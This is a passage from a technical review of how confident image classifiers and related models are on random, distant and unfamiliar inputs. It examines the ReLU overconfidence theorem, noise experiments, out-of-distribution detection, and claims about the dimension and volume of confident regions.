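The median α is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim about random inputs. An image that already had 99.9% confidence would have needed no scaling, so its α would be 1. Since every median is above 1, more than half of the unscaled static images got less than 99.9% from each of the four networks. (They could still have been above 90%.)

Much farther out, experiments agree well with the theorem's prediction. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) made far-away inputs in two ways, by multiplying static by 10,000 and by moving it 10,000 units in a random direction. They then set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar test images pass. With standard networks trained on five image collections, at least 99.4% of each kind of far-away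 input passed it too. In a CIFAR-sized image, moving 10,000 units in a random direction typically changes each pixel value by more than 100 times the difference between black and white.

Hein and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because images lie in a bounded cube. Inside the cube, a large enough ReLU network could closely imitate the classifier described earlier, whose logits shrink as inputs get farther from photographs. Outside the cube, the same network's confidence could still tend to 1 along almost every ray. The theorem is therefore compatible with a classifier being confident on almost none of the cube or on almost all of it.

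### Averaging over many sets of weights

Even infinitely far from the training data, high confidence depends on using a single set of weights. A Bayesian neural network averages its softmax outputs over many plausible sets, usually drawn from a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that with two classes this averaging keeps the limiting confidence below 1, even if only the last layer's weights vary.

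Their analysis uses a standard approximation, in which the averaged prediction behaves like an ordinary one with the gap

effective gap = m / √(1 + (π/8)s²)

where m is the mean of the logit gap over the sets of weights and s is its standard deviation. Far along a ray, m and s both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio settles down. If m = 2α and s = 3α, the effective gap tends to 1.06 and confidence to 74%. But if s is only 0.5α, confidence tends to 99.8%. A limit below 1 can therefore still be very high.

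The measured reductions in confidence varied just as widely. On static multiplied by 2,000, a plain CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98.7%, and Bayesian averaging over the last layer's weights cut this to 17.4%. On MNIST, the same method only lowered confidence from 100.0% to 99.9%, although averaging over all the layers' weights lowered it to 55.6%. The spread of the weights was chosen partly for how unsure it made the network on ordinary static, so the low figures don't come from Bayesian averaging alone. The last-layer method also reduced confidence on real CIFAR-10 test images, from 97.1% to 92.8%.

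*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining overconfidence at infinity. The method adds a random term to each logit, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units, whose variance grows as α³. The standard deviation then grows as α^1.5 and the mean only as α, so the effective gap shrinks to zero and confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes. The added variance is negligible near the training data, so predictions there barely change. This gives Bayesian ReLU networks the property that Hein and colleagues had proved for radial basis functions.

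### Networks that normalise their features

Many current architectures, including most transformers, contain a step that stops the logits from growing. Layer normalisation takes the list of d features computed for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The result always has length √d, however large the features were. If a linear output layer follows, the gap between classes i and j can't exceed

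√d · ‖w_i − w_j‖ + |b_i − b_j|

where w_i and b_i are the output weights and constant for class i. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if the logit gap grows without limit, and conclude that layer normalisation rules this out.

The theorem still applies to networks with batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks. At test time, batch normalisation shifts and rescales features by constants stored during training, so it is another linear step.

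Language models are softmax classifiers over a vocabulary of word pieces. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out that virtually all widely used language models end in a normalisation step followed by a linear layer. Normalisation puts the features on a sphere, and the linear layer stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. This limits the model's logits to that ellipse, or just inside it because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The fit is close enough to identify which of several models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, produced a given output.

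Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With 768 features and output weights that differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between two logits can reach 27.7, well past the point where softmax saturates. The bound can't be lower than the gaps at photographs, because photographs pass through the same layers. So if a normalised network gives some photographs 99.999% confidence, its architecture can't rule out the same confidence on static. Far along a ray, a ReLU network with normalised final features settles at a fixed confidence that depends on the direction, and the architecture doesn't force that confidence to be low.

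*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a result about infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the output averaged over random starting weights stays within a fixed bound for every possible input. Without any, some training sets make this average grow without limit. Small networks of ordinary width behaved the same way on one-dimensional problems. But the paper also shows that no single bound covers every set of weights that fits the training data, so the guarantee depends on how training selects among them. The guarantee is also for numerical predictions, and a bound on those does not ensure low softmax confidence.

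### Confidence can fall before it rises

Experiments at moderate distances sometimes show the opposite of what the ReLU theorem predicts at infinity. Rocha and colleagues review work by Katie Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards a constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. This prediction is close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy on ten equally common classes, the best single prediction is 10% for each class. Kang and colleagues saw this trend in eight comparisons between familiar and shifted data, with both convolutional networks and transformers.

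The two findings are compatible because confidence doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with distance from the training data. The plain CIFAR-10 network that Kristiadi and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 97.1% on CIFAR-10 test images. Its average was 62.5% on house numbers and 74.5% on scene photographs from another collection, but 98.7% on static multiplied by 2,000. High confidence on the test images and the scaled static is weak evidence about confidence on the inputs in between, which include almost all of the cube.

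## How confident trained networks are on random inputs

In tests on random images, trained networks' average confidence has ranged from 46% to 91%. The tests used different networks and different kinds of random images, and few drew the images uniformly from the whole input cube.

Hein and colleagues ran the same test on networks trained on four image datasets. The networks came from their scaling experiment and had no protection against overconfidence except weight decay.

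| Training data | Average confidence, test images | Average confidence, noise | Largest possible share of noise with ≥90% confidence | Share of noise above the level that 95% of test images exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 45% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 91% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 68% | 92.8% |

The limits in the fourth column follow from the averages, because confidence can't fall below 10% with ten classes. An average of 82.5% could mean that every noise image got 82.5%, so that none reached 90%, or that 91% of them got exactly 90% and the rest got 10%. On MNIST, at most 45% of the noise images can have reached 90%, so the claim that nearly every random input gets a confident label is false for that network and that noise.

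The last column compares noise with each network's test images. CIFAR-100 has the highest figure, even though average confidence on noise was only 61.4%, because the network was also unsure about many real photographs.

All four networks were less confident on noise than on test images, but far more confident than the 10% or 1% of a uniform prediction. Whether they were more confident on noise than on unfamiliar pictures varied by network. The MNIST network's average confidence was lower on noise than on letters, clothing or greyscale photographs. On four collections of unfamiliar photographs, the CIFAR-10 network averaged between 73.8% and 80.0% confidence, less than it did on noise.

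### Random images differ from paper to paper

Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half by drawing every pixel value uniformly at random. They then applied a blur 1 to 2.5 pixels wide to all of them and stretched the contrast back to the full range from 0 to 1, which produced images that look more like soft blobs than static.

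In blurred static, neighbouring pixel values have a correlation between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the width of the blur. In unblurred static of CIFAR size, the correlation is almost always within 0.06 of zero. A random draw from the cube would practically never produce the blurred images, so average confidence on them does not estimate how much of the cube gets confident labels.

Even a linear classifier's confidence can differ greatly between kinds of random image. The earlier classifier that averaged 7-by-7 blocks of pixels was at least 90% confident on about 5% of ordinary static images, but it would be that confident on 78% of images in which each block has a single random colour.

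Goodfellow and colleagues used much more extreme noise in 2014. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two thirds of the values fell outside the valid range. On MNIST, a typical sample lies 31 units from the centre of the cube, while the cube's corners are only 14 units away. Their main network was a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Like a ReLU network, it is piecewise linear, so we would expect high confidence based on the theorem about distant inputs.

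Any class probability above 50% counted as an error. The MNIST network made errors on 98.35% of 10,000 samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. Replacing the softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once, reduced the error rate to 68%. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of the samples, with an average confidence of 70.8%, and a radial basis function network made none. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network made errors on 93.4% of samples, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

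From these results they concluded that a random input to such models is "overwhelmingly likely to be processed incorrectly". This fairly describes their noise at a 50% threshold, but almost none of that noise was inside the cube, so the experiment can't support the same conclusion about valid images at a 90% threshold.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested Gaussian noise on three datasets and uniform noise on MNIST. Their MNIST network had three fully connected layers, and their CIFAR networks were wide residual networks.

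| Noise | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mostly outside the valid range (2014), errors only | 92.8% | – | 84.4% | – |
| Normal (2016) | 91% | – | 77% | 77% |
| Uniform (2016) | 83% | – | – | – |
| Blurred and stretched (2018) | 46.3% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Only the uniform noise samples the cube evenly, and an average confidence of 83% is compatible with anywhere from none to 91% of the inputs reaching 90%. The scaling experiment by Hein and colleagues also started from uniform noise, but it showed only that more than half of the inputs got less than 99.9% confidence. The drop on MNIST from 83% to 46.3% may not come from the noise alone, because Hein and colleagues used a convolutional network with weight decay.

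Even "normal noise" means different things in two later papers that both cite Hendrycks and Gimpel for their noise tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clips the values to the valid range, which sets about 62% of them to exactly 0 or 1. The other paper picks a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5 for each image. At 0.05, the image is almost plain grey.

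### Noise and stripes on ImageNet networks

That paper, by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, includes evidence that some large networks are unsure about nearly all static. They made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images, including uniform static, normal noise, shuffled photographs, blurred noise, plain colours and stripes. For each network they found the confidence level that 95% of ImageNet test photographs exceed, then counted how many synthetic images exceeded it too. This level was 38% for both of the networks that they use as an illustration, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. (A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them.)

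One vision transformer had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes. At most 4.2% of the images in any set exceeded its level, so at most about 17 of the 400 images of uniform static did. The network takes 384-by-384 colour images, so its input space is a cube with 442,368 dimensions. If high dimension alone made networks confident on random inputs, this network should have been confident on nearly all of them.

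The test images aren't a perfect sample of that cube, because they had the varied sizes of ImageNet photographs, and resizing them to fit the network's input would have blended neighbouring pixels somewhat. The result does not extend to every transformer. For DeiT3, a transformer of similar size with a different training method, 72.8% of the images in the worst set exceeded the level. That figure doesn't show how confident DeiT3 was, because the level differs between networks.

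Regular patterns can exceed the level more often than noise does. Bitterwolf and colleagues give detailed results for the same kind of vision transformer and for two versions of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. No black, white, grey or single-colour image exceeded the level for any of the three, and neither did any noise made only of 0s and 1s. Between 0.5% and 2.2% of blurred noise images exceeded it. For images made of horizontal colour stripes, the share was 60.5% for the ConvNeXt trained only on standard ImageNet, 13.5% for the ConvNeXt trained first on the larger collection, and 0.2% for the vision transformer.

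They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class and applying a softmax to the similarities. The smaller of two versions had confidence above the level on at most 17.0% of the images in any set, and the larger on at most 5.0%.

The low confidence of these networks fits the earlier calculation that near-ties become more common as the number of classes grows, since standard ImageNet has a thousand classes. But the number of classes can't explain why DeiT3 and the vision transformer differ, so training must matter as well.

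### The case that deep networks filter out unfamiliar inputs

Pearce and colleagues argue that drawings of two-input classifiers mislead people about confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In these drawings, the obvious way to leave the training data is to keep moving outward in the same direction, as in the theorem about ReLU networks, but an image can't move far this way. A network with two inputs also has almost no features to extract, whereas a deep image network has many layers that keep some features and discard others.

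Their explanation starts from the last layer. Let z be the list of features that the earlier layers compute, and let w_i be the output weights for class i. If we ignore the constants, which tend to be small in trained networks, the logit is

w_i·z = ‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between the features and the weights for class i. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the gap between two classes is

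‖w‖ ‖z‖ (cos θ_i − cos θ_j)

Halving ‖z‖ therefore has the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. The length of the feature vector acts as an inverse temperature, so shorter vectors give lower confidence.

Pearce and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to produce shorter vectors because of how convolutional filters work. A filter gives a large output where a patch of its input matches its pattern of weights. Training adjusts the later filters to match patterns that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image is likely to contain fewer of these patterns, and in unusual combinations, so its features are weaker and don't point clearly towards any class.

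They combine both effects in a simplified formula:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K−1) · exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K−1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the smallest angle. The formula assumes that the weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread, and that the feature vector makes the same angle with the weight vectors of all the other classes.

The paper reports the length, angle and confidence for individual pictures given to a small convolutional network trained on three classes of handwritten digits. Putting the lengths and angles into the formula gives the last column below.

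| Picture | Length of z | cos θ | Measured confidence | Confidence from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 8.1 | 0.65 | 100% | 99.98% |
| Clothing | 3.9 | 0.58 | 99.4% | 97% |
| Clothing | 2.4 | 0.27 | 68.1% | 76% |
| Clothing | 1.5 | 0.25 | 55.9% | 61% |
| Clothing | 1.3 | 0.23 | 61.1% | 56% |

The formula is accurate to within about eight percentage points here, although one of the four clothing pictures got 99.4% confidence. The account does less well for a network trained on clothing and tested on digits. That network gave two of four digits at least 99.8% confidence, and one of those digits had a longer feature vector than some of the clothing pictures.

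Confidence also depends on how the output weights are arranged. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that spreading the weight vectors evenly minimises the training loss. They found roughly this arrangement in five trained networks with between 2 and 1,000 classes. An even spread enlarges the region of feature space where a network is less confident than it is on nearly all training images.

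To test how much the arrangement of output weights matters, the three-digit network's output weights were frozen in different arrangements before the other layers were trained. Accuracy stayed above 99% in every case. With the even arrangement, a random clothing picture got lower confidence than a random digit 98.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% to 73.6% for three uneven arrangements. So networks that are similarly accurate on familiar images can differ a lot in their confidence on unfamiliar ones.

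Later work on larger networks casts doubt on the claim about length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied 44 ImageNet networks and concluded that unfamiliar images do not generally have shorter feature vectors. In SwinV2, one of the transformers it examined closely, the lengths varied greatly between and within classes. It did find short vectors for plain black or other single-colour images, which contain little for any filter to match. Filtering may therefore explain low confidence on plain images better than it explains low confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

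Pearce and colleagues also sampled from an entire input space. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels and made every pixel black or white, which leaves 2^81 possible images, or about 2.4 × 10^24. After training a convolutional network on the small digits, they drew 2^27 random images, about 134 million, and picked out the five that the network classified most confidently for each class. These images were noisy but had recognisable features of digits.

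This test was described as exhaustive, but it covered only about one image in 18 quadrillion. The images were drawn uniformly, so they are still a fair sample of the whole space. The result supports the idea that the network is most confident on inputs with features of the training classes. It covers only the top 50 images, so it does not measure what share of the random images got high confidence.

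### Using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence could still separate noise from familiar images. Their MNIST network's confidence averaged 83% on uniform noise, but a random test digit got higher confidence than a random noise image 99% of the time. For CIFAR-100 images and Gaussian noise, the figure was 88%.

The same was true of text. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative was on average 62% confident on product reviews, and the detection score was 95%. Detection was harder when the unfamiliar text resembled the training text. A program trained on newspaper articles to label parts of speech was 93% confident on blog posts, with a detection score of only 61%, not far above guessing. These tests all used real writing, so they don't measure confidence on random strings of words.

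Pearce and colleagues investigated why detection sometimes fails. They trained ResNet18, a small residual network, on each of five image collections in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The average detection score was 88.4%, using an uncertainty measure based on all the class probabilities. They attributed the 11.6-point shortfall from a perfect score to three causes.

To test for saturation, they divided the logits by ten, which did not improve the average. They then replaced the softmax with an estimate of how common each feature vector was among the training data, which gained 4.2 points. They attribute that gain to extrapolation, where unfamiliar images land in parts of feature space where confidence is higher than on the training images. The gain also includes cases where some training images are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where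 the earlier layers give familiar and unfamiliar images nearly the same features.

| Training data | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Extrapolation, the failure that two-dimensional drawings suggest, was the larger cause only for the two greyscale datasets. For the colour images, most of the loss came from overlap, which no change to the softmax could repair. Pearce and colleagues estimated this split by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the features. Any error in the fit counts as overlap, so the exact split depends on how good the fit is. It may be poor, because Müller and Hein found that the features of several large networks have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

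Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better. After further training on satellite images, pets, flowers and two other collections, they averaged 99.5%, with almost no overlap. These collections have little in common, which probably made the task easier.

Confidence remains a weak detector of unfamiliar inputs on harder tests. Müller and Hein tested their 44 networks on five collections of unfamiliar photographs. On average, the networks gave 52.7% of these photographs a confidence above the level that 95% of familiar ones exceed. The share ranged from 27.0% for the most accurate network to 72.0% for a ResNet-50.

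Some of these apparent failures come from the test collections. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 images from each of several popular collections and found that many contained ImageNet objects. In one collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images they could judge did. A network that recognises such an object with high confidence is right, but the test counts it as an error. But the vision transformer does reject static much more easily than photographs of unfamiliar animals. In a new collection that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked image by image, 51.9% of images still exceeded the network's level, compared with at most 4.2% in any set of synthetic images.

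Models that write answers to questions about pictures may need a different confidence score. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages the token probabilities in each answer. On a standard set of questions about ordinary photographs, this average was nearly constant at about 99.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A score that varies so little can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, or familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

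For image classifiers, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still recommends ranking predictions by confidence or a similar measure. Checking whether the label stays the same after small changes to the picture usually added little. The check did help with adversarial examples and photographs with added noise, where confidence in the wrong class rose. Pearce and colleagues also exclude adversarial inputs from their conclusions, which apply to images that were not chosen for their effect on the network.

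### What a random sample can miss

If none of n random inputs lands in a region, the region probably takes up less than 3/n of the input space. For 400 images, the limit is 0.75%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an MNIST network on 10,000 random images, and it gave none of them more than 50% confidence as an 8, so it would probably give that much confidence to fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such images. The region may still exist, because this only limits how common it is.

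In a large space, a very rare region can still be enormous. For example, a region that contains one in every 2^27 of the small black-and-white images has about 18 quadrillion members, yet the sample by Pearce and colleagues would have had a 37% chance of missing it. In the cubes for full-sized images, regions can be far rarer than that and still extend in thousands of directions.

A successful search for inputs that a network classifies confidently is not evidence that such inputs are common, though people sometimes treat it that way. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) suggests that confident non-examples can be found "almost everywhere" away from the training data, but it cites the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which were produced by optimisation. In the tests by Hein and colleagues, the MNIST network's average confidence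 on noise rose from 46.3% to 100.0% after an optimiser changed each pixel value by up to 0.3.

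## Searching for confident inputs from noise, and the size of the regions found

Researchers who search for confident inputs, instead of drawing them at random, have found them for almost every class they have tried. This supports the claim that a search can reach a confident region for every class. Some of these researchers also infer that the regions are enormous, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

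### Evolving fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues searched by simulated evolution, which needs only the network's outputs. Their program kept the best image so far for each class. At every step it picked one of these images, changed it at random and gave the result to the network. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image.

They made images in two ways. One started from static and changed pixel values independently. The other evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns.

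On MNIST, evolving images pixel by pixel produced unrecognisable images that were classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. The method was less successful on ImageNet, where the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had reached 99%. Evolving patterned images instead gave a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to the network's confidence on photographs.

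Pixel-by-pixel evolution seems to have done poorly because of the search method, since a third method, gradient ascent, worked on the same network. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and repeatedly changed all the pixels in the direction that raised the chosen class's probability fastest. This produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a confident region doesn't exist.

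The evolutionary search for patterned images was least successful for cats and dogs, which ImageNet splits into many classes. One explanation given in the paper is that an image that scores highly for one breed also tends to score highly for similar breeds, so the softmax divides the probability among them. If so, near-ties do hinder a search when many classes are similar.

Some fooling images also worked on networks that were not used in the search. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, 64% of the images evolved for one got the same label from the other, but only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. The program could also fool three networks with different designs at once. After 4,000 generations, it had found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes that the three networks classified with an average confidence of at least 90%.

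Nguyen and colleagues explain these results by how a classifier divides its input space. The classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is, so it has to assign every point in the cube to some class. An artificial image deep inside a class's area could then get high confidence without resembling any training example.

Their suggestion that this area can be much larger than the part that training examples occupy is hard to dispute. The classifier divides the whole cube among ten classes, so at least one class must cover a tenth of it or more, and photographs take up far less than that. But the experiments did not measure the size of any region, or how far the fooling images were from a decision boundary.

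### Raising the confidence of noise

Hein and colleagues started from the blurred noise described earlier and used 200 gradient steps to make each network more confident, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. All four of their networks, not just the MNIST one, ended with an average confidence of 100.0%.

Because the noise images' average confidence rounds to 100.0%, at most one in 200 can have ended below 90%. The optimised noise also got higher confidence than real test images. If we pick one of each at random, the test image has the higher confidence at most 3.5% of the time.

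The limit of 0.3 is generous, however, because it allows a CIFAR-sized image to move up to 16.6 units, almost three quarters of the typical distance between two random points in the cube. The optimiser could also raise whichever class was easiest. The experiment therefore shows that noise is usually within this distance of a confident region for some class, but not that it is this close to one for every class.

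### Random slices through input space

Fort and colleagues did search for particular classes, and made the task harder by allowing the optimiser to change the image in only a few directions. Their method relies on the fact that, in a space of D dimensions, two randomly placed flat subspaces, such as lines or planes, generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane generally meet, because 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines usually miss.

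We can therefore measure the dimension of an unknown flat set by cutting the space with random slices. If 72-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space reliably intersect the set, and lower-dimensional ones don't, the set has 3,000 dimensions. Fort and colleagues apply the same rule to confident regions, which are not flat.

For each trial they chose a training image x₀ from a different class and d random perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d. The optimiser could then make only images of the form

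x = x₀ + θ₁v₁ + … + θ_d v_d

and adjusted the numbers θ to raise the probability of the target class. They repeated this ten times for each value of d, fitted a curve to the highest probabilities reached, and read off the d at which the curve crossed 50%. The effective dimension of the region is D minus this value.

For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000. An optimiser could therefore usually reach any class from an unrelated photograph by adjusting fewer than 72 numbers instead of 3,072. The method as described doesn't limit pixel values, so some of the images found may lie outside the cube of valid pixel values.

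Effective dimension here does not mean the number of directions in which one can move while staying inside the region. It measures how large the region looks from the starting image. Imagine projecting the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around x₀, as the night sky appears to an observer. The effective dimension is the square of the projection's Gaussian width:

w = average over random g of the largest value of g·u

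where u ranges over the projected points, measured from x₀, and g is a list of D independent standard normal numbers.

Inside a solid ball, for example, one can move in all D = 3,072 directions, whatever the ball's radius. But its effective dimension is about D·r²/R², where r is its radius and R is the distance from the starting image to its centre. If r is a tenth of R, the effective dimension is only about 31. It reaches 3,000 when r is 98.8% of R, which puts the starting image just outside the ball.

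A region can also have a high effective dimension but almost no volume. For example, almost every infinite line crosses a slab 0.001 units wide that cuts straight across the cube. The slab's effective dimension is therefore at least 3,071, but by Ball's bound it takes up at most 0.14% of the cube. The confident regions of the two-class linear classifier with weights of 0.1 are a less extreme case. Almost every line reaches both regions, but together they take up only 17% of the cube.

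### Ties between two to ten classes

Fort and colleagues used the same method to find ties, giving the optimiser a target of equal probabilities. Results varied little between random slices of the same dimension. For several two-, three- and four-way ties, the search also needed slices of similar dimension in two separately trained networks.

An optimiser can therefore find near-ties even when they are extremely rare among random inputs. Exact ten-way ties in the CIFAR-10 cube, for example, normally form a 3,063-dimensional set, which has no volume.

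### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues make the strongest claim about the size of confident regions, which they call perceptual manifolds. They argue that each class's region has a dimension close to D, even at 90% confidence, and therefore fills nearly all of image space. They say this explains why adversarial examples exist.

To collect samples from a region, they started with uniform noise and used gradient ascent to raise the log-probability of the class. After each step they clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, and they stopped once the probability passed the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the region's dimension in two ways.

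The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out in different directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Equal variance in every direction gives D, and a single direction with all the variance gives 1.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first for a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples, so in high dimensions the two distances are almost always nearly equal. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so this method gives only a lower bound for large regions.

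A wide residual network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of at least 500. For photographs of one class, the figures were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000.

They also tested CLIP, replacing the softmax threshold with a minimum similarity of 0.6 between the image and a text description. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a short description that matches them, and static scores about 0.25, so the search had to reach a score well above that of real photographs. For full-size images, the participation ratio was over 135,000 and the nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 3,450. A description made of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

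### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

The samples begin as static, which already spreads almost equally in every direction. If a search stops after a short move, the result keeps nearly all of that spread. We can check how much this matters by calculating the participation ratio of N static images that no optimiser has touched:

participation ratio ≈ D / (1 + D/N)

| Region sampled | Photographs | Samples from the region | A million untouched static images |
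|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | about 20 | over 130,000 | 130,800 |
| CLIP, 32-by-32 images | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 | 3,063 |
| CLIP, 224-by-224 images | about 20 | over 135,000 | 130,800 |

For the two standard classifiers, the reported dimension is almost exactly that of the noise the search started from. The figure for full-size CLIP images is slightly above the value in the last column, which would make sense if the sample contained about 1.3 million images.

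The term D/N comes from the finite number of samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that small samples strongly bias the participation ratio, and they propose a correction. Correcting the bias here would raise the participation ratio for pure noise to the full D, but it wouldn't remove the influence of the starting noise.

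The distances support this reading. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from a random static image to a confident region falls towards zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios. Such an image lies at a squared distance of about 256 from the centre of the CIFAR-10 cube, so moving it slightly barely changes the overall spread.

The narrow slab shows why we can infer so little about the region from this result. A random static image is about 0.29 units from a slab through the centre of the cube. Suppose a search moves a million static images straight to the slab. The samples lose nearly all their spread in one direction out of 3,072, so their participation ratio falls by about 1, to 3,062. Yet the slab takes up only about 0.14% of the cube, and making it a thousand times thinner would barely change the participation ratio.

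The result for the gibberish description also fits this explanation. If the starting noise determines most of the measured dimension, the choice of target text should matter little.

The comparison with photographs has a separate problem. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the inputs a network would accept as a cat with a collection of cat photographs, but people would also accept a cat photograph with faint static added as a cat. Static can change an image in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of all images that people confidently call cats also has full dimension. That set may well be far smaller than the network's region, but these estimates don't show by how much.

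Published participation ratios for photographs disagree. Fort and colleagues reported about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 in the later paper. They also reported that about 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to about 121, so the figure of 260 must be an error or come from a different definition. Either way, photographs have a much lower participation ratio than static.

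### Full dimension does not mean large volume

We can show without an experiment that every non-empty confident region has the full D dimensions, however robust the network is. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if an image has a probability above 90%, all sufficiently similar images do too. The region therefore contains a small ball of inputs around that image, cut off at most by the sides of the cube.

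A region can have all 3,072 dimensions of the CIFAR-10 cube and still fill almost none of its volume. For example, a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of 0.9 has a volume of 0.9^3,072, or about 10^−141. A region that was literally 3,060-dimensional would have no volume, just like the ten-way ties.

The classes also can't each fill nearly all of the input space. Two classes can't both have a probability above 90% for the same input, so their regions don't overlap and the regions' shares of the cube add up to at most 1. The regions therefore average at most 10% of the cube each with ten classes, and at most 0.1% with a thousand. Yet the standard CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 for all ten classes.

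Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with distance through a simplified model. They replace the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred on a random point in the cube, and calculate its average squared distance from another random point:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in every direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so it can't reduce the separation there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the points are typically √(d/6) apart, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

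In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance drops from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 at full dimension. Two random points have an average squared distance of 512. (The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, because it treats a stretched ellipsoid as a sphere.)

But the drop depends on the ellipsoid's chosen size, because high dimension brings the region close only if the region is also very wide. When d = D, the first term disappears, leaving only the term with R. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a squared distance of about 468, hardly less than the 509 for a 20-dimensional one.

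The ellipsoids in the simulation are too wide to be realistic. Salvatore and colleagues chose semi-axes of 6 to 30 to match the estimated volume of a standard network's region, but a full-dimensional ellipsoid of this size has roughly 10^275 times the volume of the cube meant to contain that region. Estimating a volume by fitting an ellipsoid to samples doesn't work here, because an ellipsoid fitted in the same way to uniform static would also be vastly larger than the cube.

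### Estimating volume by counting inputs

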